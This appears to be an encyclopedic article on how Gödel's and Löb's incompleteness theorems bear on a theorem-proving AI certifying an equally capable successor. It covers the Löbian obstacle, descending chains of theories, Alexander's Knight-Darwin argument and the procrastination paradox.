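# Whether incompleteness theorems limit AI systems certifying equally capable successors

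## What Gödel's and Löb's theorems say about self-certification

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem (1955) goes further. If such a system cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that the statement holds if the system proves it.

Gödel's and Löb's theorems come up in discussions of artificial intelligence because an AI system (the parent) might design a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, and be asked to certify that successor before it runs. If both reason in the same formal system, a proof that the successor never reaches a false conclusion would also prove that the parent never does, and the theorems rule out such a proof for ordinary formal systems. How much this matters depends on the exact hypotheses and on what the parent was meant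 to certify.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements. The set may be infinite, but a computer must be able to tell whether any given statement is in it. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can also check proofs. A theorem is a statement that has a proof.

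The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* builds it from seven axioms and a scheme. Under the first three axioms, 0 does not come next after any number, no two numbers have the same next number, and every number except 0 comes next after some other. The remaining four give the rules for addition and multiplication. The scheme is induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for a number, also holds for the next. Each property that can be expressed in PA's language has its own induction axiom, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise them all by their form.

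A theory is consistent if it has no proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness implies consistency, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that the enlarged theory is consistent too, but the new axiom is false, and the theory uses it to prove its own inconsistency. A successor that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself but would still believe falsehoods. So even if a parent could certify that its successor's theory is consistent, that would not show that the successor's beliefs are true.

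### The second theorem and its hypotheses

PA is about numbers, so it can prove things about its own proofs only if they are coded as numbers. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. Because proof checking is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the statement coded by the second. Adding "there is some first number such that" to the front of this formula gives one that expresses that a statement is provable. Logicians write □φ for the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves φ. If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction, the sentence ¬□⊥, also written Con(T), expresses that T is consistent.

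By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent, a machine can list its axioms, it contains enough arithmetic, and □ is a standard provability predicate for it.

For the usual proofs, "enough arithmetic" means roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. Set theories also qualify because they can reproduce arithmetic.

The theorem is false without the condition on □, which is easy to overlook. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a different predicate, under which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. In a consistent theory, this gives exactly the same theorems as the usual definition. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. PA has an explicit proof that 0 ≠ 1, with some code k, so a Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code no larger than k, and PA can rule out those finitely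 many numbers one at a time. This "consistency proof" is correct but nearly worthless, because Rosser's definition excludes any proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than k.

A standard predicate satisfies three conditions, which Löb distilled from earlier work by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays:

- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **P2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **P3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

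P1 holds because a proof is a finite object, and T can reproduce the computation that checks it. P2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ with one extra line. P3 is P1 proved inside T. For PA, *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that the details fill about a dozen tedious pages. Machine-checked proofs offer some protection against errors in such pages. Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, developed both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and their version of the second theorem does not assume that the theory is sound.

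### Löb's theorem, step by step

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had raised in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability: does T prove it or not? T does prove it, and the reason is much more general. Under the hypotheses above, Löb showed:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The proof needs one more tool, the diagonal lemma, which supplies sentences that refer to themselves. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence S such that T proves "S holds if and only if the code of S has that property". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ, and apply the lemma to the property "if T proves the sentence with this code, then φ". T then proves each of these lines in turn:

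1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. S, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □S, from line 8 by P1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption is first used at line 7. The earlier lines are facts about provability that T can prove for any φ. The argument has the same shape as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" can seemingly be used to prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot express truth in general. But arithmetic can express provability, and the same reasoning applied to provability yields a theorem.

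Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the contradiction ⊥. If T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, then by elementary logic it proves □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it then proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

For the parent and its successor, the general form matters more than this special case. The soundness schema for T, its natural way to express trust in its own theorems, is the list of statements "if T proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that all of PA's theorems are true, but that PA proves an instance of the schema only when it proves φ itself. Take Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is a sum of two primes. Before the successor starts work, a parent that reasons in PA might try to prove that if the successor ever proves the conjecture in PA,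 then the conjecture is true. If the parent could prove this, it could already prove the conjecture itself. The literature on theorem-proving agents calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

### Why a self-issued proof would reassure nobody

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Even if consistent theories could also prove their own consistency, such a proof would not distinguish them from inconsistent ones, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem takes away less than it may seem to. In fact, the theorem implies that if a theory T meets its other hypotheses and proves Con(T), then T is inconsistent. Similarly, when a parent system uses its own logic to vouch for a successor, someone who doubts that logic has no reason to accept the parent's proof.

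The more serious loss from Gödel's second theorem is Hilbert's hope of justifying powerful theories with a much weaker one that nobody seriously doubts. Whatever a weaker theory proves, a stronger theory that contains it also proves. ZFC, the standard set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all their work, cannot prove its own consistency, so PA, which ZFC contains, cannot prove it either. A weaker, trusted reasoner therefore cannot prove the consistency of a logically stronger one, and this limit would remain even if nobody cared about self-certification.

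### What the theorems leave untouched

Given a particular number n and statement φ, T can still determine by computation whether n codes a proof of φ. It can also prove "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each particular n and φ. If n codes such a proof, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, T refutes the "if" part, and the conditional again follows. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) calls this explicit reflection and traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when T has to infer φ from the claim that some proof of φ exists, without having a specific proof.

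A stronger theory can prove T sound. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice) does this for PA. It proves that the set of natural numbers exists, defines what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of that set, and shows that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, so PA cannot carry out this argument itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, unprovability in these theorems is always relative to a system. Mathematicians have good consistency proofs for many theories.

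Trust in ZF then needs its own justification. Anyone who thinks ZF is sound can add Con(ZF) as an axiom, but the resulting theory cannot prove its own consistency, and the same is true each time the step is repeated. Someone who doubts ZF would also get little reassurance from a theory that assumes more.

Some weak theories can prove their own consistency. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) reviews some 25 years of work on them. Willard's theories include an axiom that refers to itself, roughly "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one". Such an axiom is easy to write down, but adding it to PA makes the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's argument. Willard found theories weak enough to include it and remain consistent. Whether a theory remains consistent depends on which operations it proves total, meaning that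 they always have a result. Multiplication, for example, is total if any two numbers have a product.

Small changes to a theory can determine whether it can prove its own consistency. One family of Willard's theories proves that addition is total but not that multiplication is. These theories prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a style of proof without modus ponens (the rule for inferring ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ"). With modus ponens, no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it proves even that every number has a next one, according to results that Willard credits to Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others. A theory that proves multiplication total cannot prove its own consistency even for tableaux.

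Willard's theories keep a surprising amount of arithmetic, including counterparts, in a revised language, of all PA's theorems that say some mechanically checkable property holds of every number. To prove their own consistency, they give up short proofs that some very large numbers exist. For example, squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2^(2^100), which no computer could write out. A theory in which any two numbers provably have a product can prove in about a hundred short steps that this number exists, but Willard's theories have no comparably short proof. Willard replies that engineering has no use for such numbers, while a reasoning machine does need some grasp of its own consistency. He may be right, but the theory proves its consistency only because Willard made that statement an axiom, and the evidence that the axiom introduces no contradiction is a proof in ordinary mathematics, outside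 the theory. An AI confined to such a system would also be unable to prove that any two numbers have a product.

A more disputed exception concerns PA itself. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that Hilbert understood consistency as an endless series of statements, one for each derivation, that the derivation contains no contradiction. Proving the series requires a procedure that turns any derivation into a proof of its statement, and a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls this pair a selector proof and gives one for PA that PA can formalise. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the result to ZF and many similar theories, using the fact that any given derivation uses only finitely many axioms. The theory can prove that those axioms are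 consistent, so it can prove that the derivation does not end in a contradiction.

All of this is consistent with Gödel, and neither author claims otherwise. PA proves "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". To reach Con(PA), it would have to remove the inner "PA proves", which is the kind of step Löb's theorem blocks. Artemov nevertheless concludes that the perceived logical barriers to self-verifying AI are gone. This is hard to accept, because the argument for the sentence PA proves is easy and works just as well if PA is inconsistent. Either x is not a proof of 0 = 1, and PA can confirm this by checking, or it is one, and then PA proves everything.

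Artemov answers such objections by saying that the assurance comes from an informal mathematical argument, which would fail for an inconsistent theory, and that formalising it in PA only shows that it uses no outside assumptions. This has some force as a defence of Hilbert. But a parent deciding whether to approve a successor would learn only that no particular derivation is a contradiction, not whether the successor's conclusions are true. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) also finds a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, and suggests a more modest use for such proofs, which is to show that one theory is consistent if another is.

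### Three meanings of "equally capable"

A successor can be as capable as its parent in logical strength, computing power or general ability, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern only logical strength. Two systems have equal logical strength if they prove the same theorems. They have equal computing power if they can carry out the same computations with the same time and memory, and equal general ability if they do equally well at the tasks people care about, such as writing software or planning an experiment.

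A system's logical strength and its practical capability can easily differ. Suppose a parent reasons in ZF on an old laptop and its successor reasons in PA on a data centre. Once the parent has proved that the successor's program follows PA's rules, it can prove that every theorem the successor will ever produce is true, even though the successor may find in a second what would take the parent a century. If a PA reasoner on the data centre instead designs a copy of its logic for the laptop, it cannot prove that successor sound, even though the laptop is the weaker machine by any practical standard.

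Limits on computation, such as Rice's theorem on what algorithms can decide about programs, are separate results with their own proofs and hypotheses. General ability has no agreed mathematical definition that a theorem could use. A proof that a successor reasons soundly would not settle whether it pursues the goals its makers intend. An AI system whose conclusions do not come from a fixed list of axioms has no logical strength in the relevant sense, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not apply to it until someone specifies a formal system in which the AI, or whoever certifies it, must give proofs.

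## A theorem-proving agent that must approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe an agent that acts only on proofs, and ask whether it could approve building another agent like itself. They call agents that can do this "tiling" agents, because each one builds the next to the same pattern, like tiles across a floor. The most obvious design does not tile, because it lets an agent approve successors that reason in a weaker theory than its own, but not ones that reason in the same theory.

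### The successor's rule

The parent and the successor share a goal, G, and both reason in a theory T, such as PA. The successor performs an act only if it has found a proof in T that the act achieves G. The parent follows the same rule, and building the successor is one of its possible acts. Before building the successor, the parent must therefore find a proof in T that doing so achieves G.

Suppose two registers (memory cells that each hold a number) start at 0, and the goal is for them to hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. The answer is 2 and 6, but the parent has not worked this out and wants to hand the problem to a faster successor. The successor writes to the registers only once it has a proof that its numbers are right, and the parent does not know whether it will ever find one. If the product had to be 17, no pair of numbers would work, and the registers would stay at 0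 forever. The parent's own rule is too strict here, because to prove that building the successor achieves the goal, the parent would have to do much of the successor's work first.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a more relaxed criterion, "the goal is achieved or nothing is disturbed". In the example, the registers must either end up holding a correct pair or still hold 0 and 0. The parent must also prove that a successor that never acts leaves the registers unchanged, which is easy to see from the design. The relaxed criterion only protects against harm. A program that does nothing satisfies it, so the parent needs some other reason to think the successor will be useful.

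### Why the parent reasons in general terms

If the parent could work out in advance exactly what the successor would do, it could check each act itself without having to trust the successor, but then it would hardly need one. Someone who could predict a chess grandmaster's every move could play as well as the grandmaster. A weaker player can predict only something more general, such as that the grandmaster will win.

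Under the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, any self-improving agent must think about its smarter successors in abstract terms, since an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the principle this way in *New report*, its announcement of a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected payoff, does not reflect this principle. They study agents that use formal proofs because they know of no better model of abstract reasoning, though they concede that real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone.

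Under this principle, a theorem-proving parent may prove things about "every act the successor performs", but its argument may not start from a list of those acts. The register example is useful only if we assume that the parent cannot try all the pairs that add up to 8, although it could do so given enough time.

### The step the parent cannot take

Write Safe(b) for the statement that act b achieves the goal or disturbs nothing. The parent can read the successor's program and see that the part that writes to the registers runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. So it can prove:

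1. For every act b, if the successor performs b, then T proves Safe(b).

To approve the successor, it needs:

2. For every act b, if the successor performs b, then Safe(b).

The parent can prove that the successor will take an act b only if the theory T proves Safe(b), but it needs to prove that the successor will take b only if Safe(b) is true. To get from the first claim to the second, it needs "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which is an instance of the soundness schema for T. The parent itself reasons in T, so by Löb's theorem it can trust the successor's judgement only about acts that it could have approved by itself. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle.

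The difficulty arises even with the small numbers in the example. Suppose the parent wants to prove that the successor will never write 3 and 5. Their product is 15, and T needs only a few lines to refute the claim that it is 12. The successor would write 3 and 5 only if T also proved that claim, which would make T inconsistent. The parent can follow all of this reasoning, but it cannot conclude that the successor will never write 3 and 5, because it would then have proved that T is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out. The parent lacks this proof even though the successor has no bug or goal of its own and the parent has no particular reason to suspect T.

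The same difficulty arises for a single agent deciding whether to leave itself running until tomorrow, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it has not yet seen.

The obstacle can also arise in models of agents that do not mention PA. Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists often model an agent's knowledge or belief with an operator that behaves much like □. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for such operators from self-referential sentences and the counterparts of conditions P1 to P3. Standard logics of knowledge, such as S4 and S5, include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This is the soundness schema, so once self-referential sentences are available, Löb's theorem lets the agent prove everything. KD45, a standard logic of belief, assumes only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but with self-referential sentences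 this also makes the logic inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem.

The obstacle arises only if the successor's theory is at least as strong as the parent's, meaning that it proves everything the parent's theory proves. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. It allows induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers, but only for properties that a computer can check. A parent that used Gentzen's theory could prove that a successor reasoning in PA is consistent, although the successor would prove some theorems that the parent could not. Consistency would be enough for the registers, because a consistent successor that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove that 3 times 5 is 12. It may not be enough for goals that a finite calculation cannot settle, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

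### Successors that grow weaker

If the parent lacks a statement of trust in T, the natural repair is to add one as an axiom. Let T+1 be T plus axioms stating that T's theorems are true. A parent that reasons in T+1 can then take the missing step and approve a successor that reasons in T.

The new axioms cover only what T proves without them, so a parent that reasons in T+1 still cannot approve a successor that reasons in T+1. By Löb's theorem, the theory would become inconsistent if it included an axiom asserting the truth of everything it proves, including what it proves using that axiom. To approve a successor in T+1, the parent must reason in T+2, which adds the soundness of T+1, and so on. A parent that starts with T+3 can build a successor with T+2, which can build one with T+1, which can build one with T. The agent with T cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T.

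Starting much higher still does not let the line of successors continue forever. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity: after all the finite ones comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The theory T+ω combines T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. A parent in T+ω can approve a successor in T+n for any finite n, but from there the line has at most n more generations. A parent in T+(ω+1) can approve a successor in T+ω, which only delays the choice of n by one generation. No strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals goes on forever, so every line of successors built this way ends, even if the first agent can make it arbitrarily long.

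The successors lose actual theorems as they get weaker, and Goodstein sequences show how. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

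Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. For each particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, and it can even prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it cannot go from "PA proves it for every number" to "it is true for every number". This is the same step that the parent could not take with its successor, and PA+1 can take it. So a parent in PA+1 can approve a plan that waits for a Goodstein sequence to finish, whatever the starting number, while its successor in PA can approve the plan only for one starting number at a time.

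The new axioms must say, for each property, that any number T proves to have the property does have it. If PA+1 were only PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, it would not prove Goodstein's theorem either. The parent needs the stronger axioms anyway, because it reasons about all of the successor's actions at once.

Hardly any engineering problem depends on Goodstein sequences, so an agent could probably descend many levels before anyone noticed a difference in its work. The problem is that each generation must understand less mathematics than the one before, whereas people who worry about self-improving AI, or hope for it, imagine each generation understanding more.

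### Quit, continue or explode

The descending chain might suggest that agents that share a theory can never trust each other. A small model from an online post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, shows that they sometimes can. ("Löbstacle" is a nickname for the Löbian obstacle.)

The model has an endless row of agents, numbered from 0, and each can quit, explode or continue. An agent gets 0 for quitting and −10 for exploding. If agent n continues, it gets 1/2ⁿ plus whatever the next agent gets. If they all continue, as they should, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If agent 0 continues but agent 1 explodes, agent 0 gets 1 − 10 = −9.

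All the agents reason in PA. Each has a finite list of pairs, made up of an act and a payoff, sorted from the highest payoff to the lowest. The agent goes down the list and takes the first act for which PA proves that it pays at least the listed amount. (This is an idealisation, because no program can always find out whether a proof exists.)

Suppose agent 1's list begins with exploding for a payoff of 1. Exploding actually yields −10, and PA can prove this, so agent 1 will explode only if PA is inconsistent. Agent 0 cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that agent 1 will not explode, or that continuing yields more than −9. It can prove that quitting yields 0. If 0 is among the payoffs on its list, agent 0 quits. Agent 1 would not have exploded, so agent 0 gives up a payoff of at least 1 by quitting.

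Suppose instead that each list begins with continuing, for a payoff slightly below what the agent gets if everybody continues (less than 2 for agent 0, less than 1 for agent 1, and so on), and that PA can prove the lists have this form. Let φ be the statement that every agent continues. Löb's theorem now implies that φ is true. If PA proves φ, it also proves that continuing gives each agent more than the first payoff on its list. Each agent's first search then succeeds, so every agent continues and φ is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it proves φ.

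The two cases differ in what an agent would do if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so each agent would take the first act on its list. Agent 0 cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, but it can accept that possibility if the first act is harmless. *A simple model of the loebstacle* also describes lists that put quitting, for a small positive payoff, before continuing. The agents still continue, because the worst an inconsistent PA could cause is the next agent quitting.

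So in this model, agents of exactly equal logical strength can rely on one another. But this trust is fragile, because the same logic, acts and payoffs lead to success or failure depending on which question each agent asks first. Nobody designing a realistic agent could expect all the dangerous options to come late in the search. The post concludes that such loops do not look like a robust foundation for trust in successors.

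### Alexander's falling measure of knowledge

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff get their descending ordinals from a particular series of theories. Samuel Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, finds a similar descent without fixing a theory. He considers an idealised artificial general intelligence (AGI) that writes another without help and knows that everything the child knows is true.

Alexander measures an AGI's knowledge using computer programs that print other programs. He defines Intuitive Ordinal Notations as the smallest set of programs such that a program is in the set exactly when everything it prints is also in the set. Each program in the set has a level, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the levels of everything it prints. The program "End" prints nothing, so it is in the set and has level 0. A program that prints "End" has level 1, and a program that prints that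 program has level 2. A short loop that prints programs of level 0, 1, 2 and so on without stopping has level ω. An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the levels of all the programs it knows to be in the set.

To reach a higher level, the AGI has to find a pattern in the programs it has so far and write a program that sums up the whole pattern. No AGI can reach every level, because no program lists exactly the programs in the set. Such a program would itself belong to the set, and its level would have to be higher than itself.

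The proof that the parent outscores the child takes only a few steps:

1. Imagine that someone orders the child to spend eternity listing all the programs that it knows to be in the set.
2. The parent knows the child's code, so it can write a program P that prints this list.
3. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is in the set.
4. So the parent knows that P is in the set too, and its score is higher than P's level.
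5. P's level is the smallest ordinal above everything on the child's list, which is the child's score.

Because ordinals cannot decrease forever, a line of truthful AGIs must end if each one writes the next alone, knowing the next one's code and that it is truthful. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, a principle Charles Darwin defended, by which no organism fertilises itself for an unlimited number of generations. If an AGI printed a copy of itself and knew that the copy was truthful, the score they share would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. So an AGI of this sort that knows its own code does not know that it is truthful.

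Alexander's argument applies even if the child is much faster than the parent, because the parent does not have to simulate the child. It only pastes the child's code into a larger program and reasons about what that program prints. Adding randomness does not change the result. If the parent knows only that the child is one of several possible programs, it must know that all of them are truthful, so each scores below the parent.

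The argument fails if two AGIs write a child together and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. If they trust each other, they can both trust the child, but neither can write P, so the child may outscore them both. However, if one AGI created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still score below this grandparent. The child can outscore its parents only because neither knows its full code, yet most people who want a parent to certify its successor would want the parent to inspect that code.

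How much the falling score matters depends on what Alexander means by "knows". An AGI knows a fact if it would eventually list it, given unlimited time to list everything it knows, and its knowledge includes everything that follows logically from it. In this sense the parent already knows whatever the child knows, because it could run the child's program and accept each fact the program produced. The score therefore doesn't count speed, even if the child finds in an afternoon what would take its parent a million years. Alexander acknowledges that the child may be faster and better at solving problems, and that some may prefer to call the score a "mathematical-knowledge-level" instead of intelligence.

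The agents also learn nothing from the world. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019), an earlier and more formal version of the argument, compares them to a system left in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems. Alexander nevertheless takes the result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design successively better machines. That conclusion seems too strong, because a child that runs experiments can learn things that its parent could not have deduced from the child's code. A child that is merely faster could also start an explosion by any practical standard, even as its score went down.

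Alexander's result relies on a technical assumption that also bears on the chain T+3, T+2, T+1, T. Logicians have constructed infinite descending chains of theories, which look like counterexamples to his result. Alexander replies that those constructions work only for languages less expressive than the one his AGIs understand, in which they can talk about the set of all notations. He may well be right about his AGIs, but his reply means that finite descent depends on how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series and Alexander's score are built, and doesn't have to hold for every way one reasoner could vouch for the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff went on to build theories in which a successor need not be weaker than its parent, though these theories have odd properties of their own.

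### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that they do not think the Gödelian difficulty will block AI, and that they are not proposing their formalism as a design for a real AI. They wanted to start on the vague question of how an agent could keep its goals through many rewrites of itself, by finding a simple version in which something precise goes wrong.

Some later writers describe the result more strongly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with an obstacle "forbidding full certification of a structural successor". This is correct if full certification means a proof, in the parent's own theory, that everything the successor proves in that theory is true. If it means that a parent can establish what it needs to know about its successor, the claim goes well beyond the 2013 paper. The 2026 paper itself concludes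 only that such constraints limit recursive self-improvement, not that they rule it out.

Early sceptics asked why the problem would come up in practice, since evolution produced humans, who plan ahead, change their minds and mostly trust their future selves, without having to deal with Löb's theorem. Defenders of the research answered that evolution did not need to get this right very reliably, whereas an AI that must keep the same goal through thousands of self-rewrites would. This is a fair point about how reliable such an AI would have to be, but it does not show that the AI would have to achieve that reliability by proving theorems about its own theory.

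The obstacle depends most on the assumption that an agent may act only on a proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

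## Logics built so that a successor can keep the same strength

The chain T+3, T+2, T+1, T runs out because it has a last theory, and an agent using that theory cannot approve a successor that uses the same one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also presents two ways to avoid this limit while still requiring a proof for every act. In Herreshoff's construction, the sequence of theories descends forever. In a construction by Benja Fallenstein, every agent uses the same theory, which contains a number that nobody specifies. In December 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed another solution, based on a notion of "assertible" statements that is weaker than truth.

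### A chain of theories with no last member

Suppose T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on each consist of PA plus axioms stating that the next theory's theorems are true. An agent in T₀ could then approve a successor in T₁, which could approve one in T₂, and so on forever. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, a note on a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, Stiennon explains that this definition picks out exactly one sequence, even though each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from.

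Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows this if we let φ be the statement "all these theories are inconsistent":

1. Suppose PA proves φ. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, and therefore consistent. So every Tₙ proves a contradiction, and φ is true.
3. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".
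4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. PA's theorems are true, so all the theories are inconsistent.

Herreshoff avoids this by attaching a condition to each theory's trust in the next. For every property φ, Tₙ has the axiom:

*If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then every number that Tₙ₊₁ proves to have φ does have φ.*

If ZF is consistent, Tₙ can confirm the condition by checking the numbers from 0 to n, and so prove Tₙ₊₁ sound. Each agent can therefore still approve the next. But PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence will succeed in this check, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails at step 3. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes a very similar sequence by the logician Albert Visser.

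The proof that T₀ is consistent starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Let k be the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF. From Tₖ onwards the condition is false, so the extra axioms add nothing to PA. Then Tₖ₋₁ amounts to PA+1, Tₖ₋₂ to PA+2, and T₀ to PA+k. ZF can prove that all of these are consistent, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZF is, and the later theories are too, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

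The theories are equally strong only by their proof-theoretic ordinal, a coarser measure than having the same theorems. This ordinal measures roughly how long an ordering can be before a theory can no longer prove that every descent along it ends. The theorems differ because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. Since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, the ordinal never rises along the sequence. Ordinals cannot keep falling forever, so it stays the same from some theory onwards, and a designer can start the line of agents there. Fallenstein uses this argument for a related sequence in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

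Every agent in the line also keeps the ability to prove mathematical results such as Goodstein's theorem, because every theory in Herreshoff's sequence contains PA+1, PA+2 and so on.

The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to each theory. The condition then holds for every n, and PA can prove that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. (If Tₙ₊₁ contradicted the new axiom, it would prove ZF inconsistent. The enlarged Tₙ rules this out because it includes the new axiom and takes Tₙ₊₁'s theorems to be true.) The argument from Löb's theorem now works, so the enlarged theories are all inconsistent. If adding a statement makes a theory inconsistent, the theory already proves that the statement is false, so each original theory proves that ZF is inconsistent.

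This could lead an agent to make a bad decision. Suppose its goal is to press a button, and it considers a plan to check the numbers one by one and press the button when it finds a code for a contradiction in ZF. T₀ proves that this search will end, so an agent that reasons in T₀ could approve the plan. If ZF is consistent, the search will never end and the agent will never press the button.

### The procrastination paradox

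An agent can make the same mistake without thinking about set theory. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that it will press the button later. It concludes that it will press the button eventually either way, so it can safely wait. The agent reasons like this at every step and never presses the button.

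An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button, because it cannot get from "I will have a proof that I press the button later" to "I will press the button later" and so cannot justify waiting. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox some other way.

The paradox extends beyond Herreshoff's construction. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound. All such theories have only nonstandard models, meaning they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. The contradiction in ZF that T₀ predicts can sit at one of these extra numbers, which an agent counting up from 0 never reaches.

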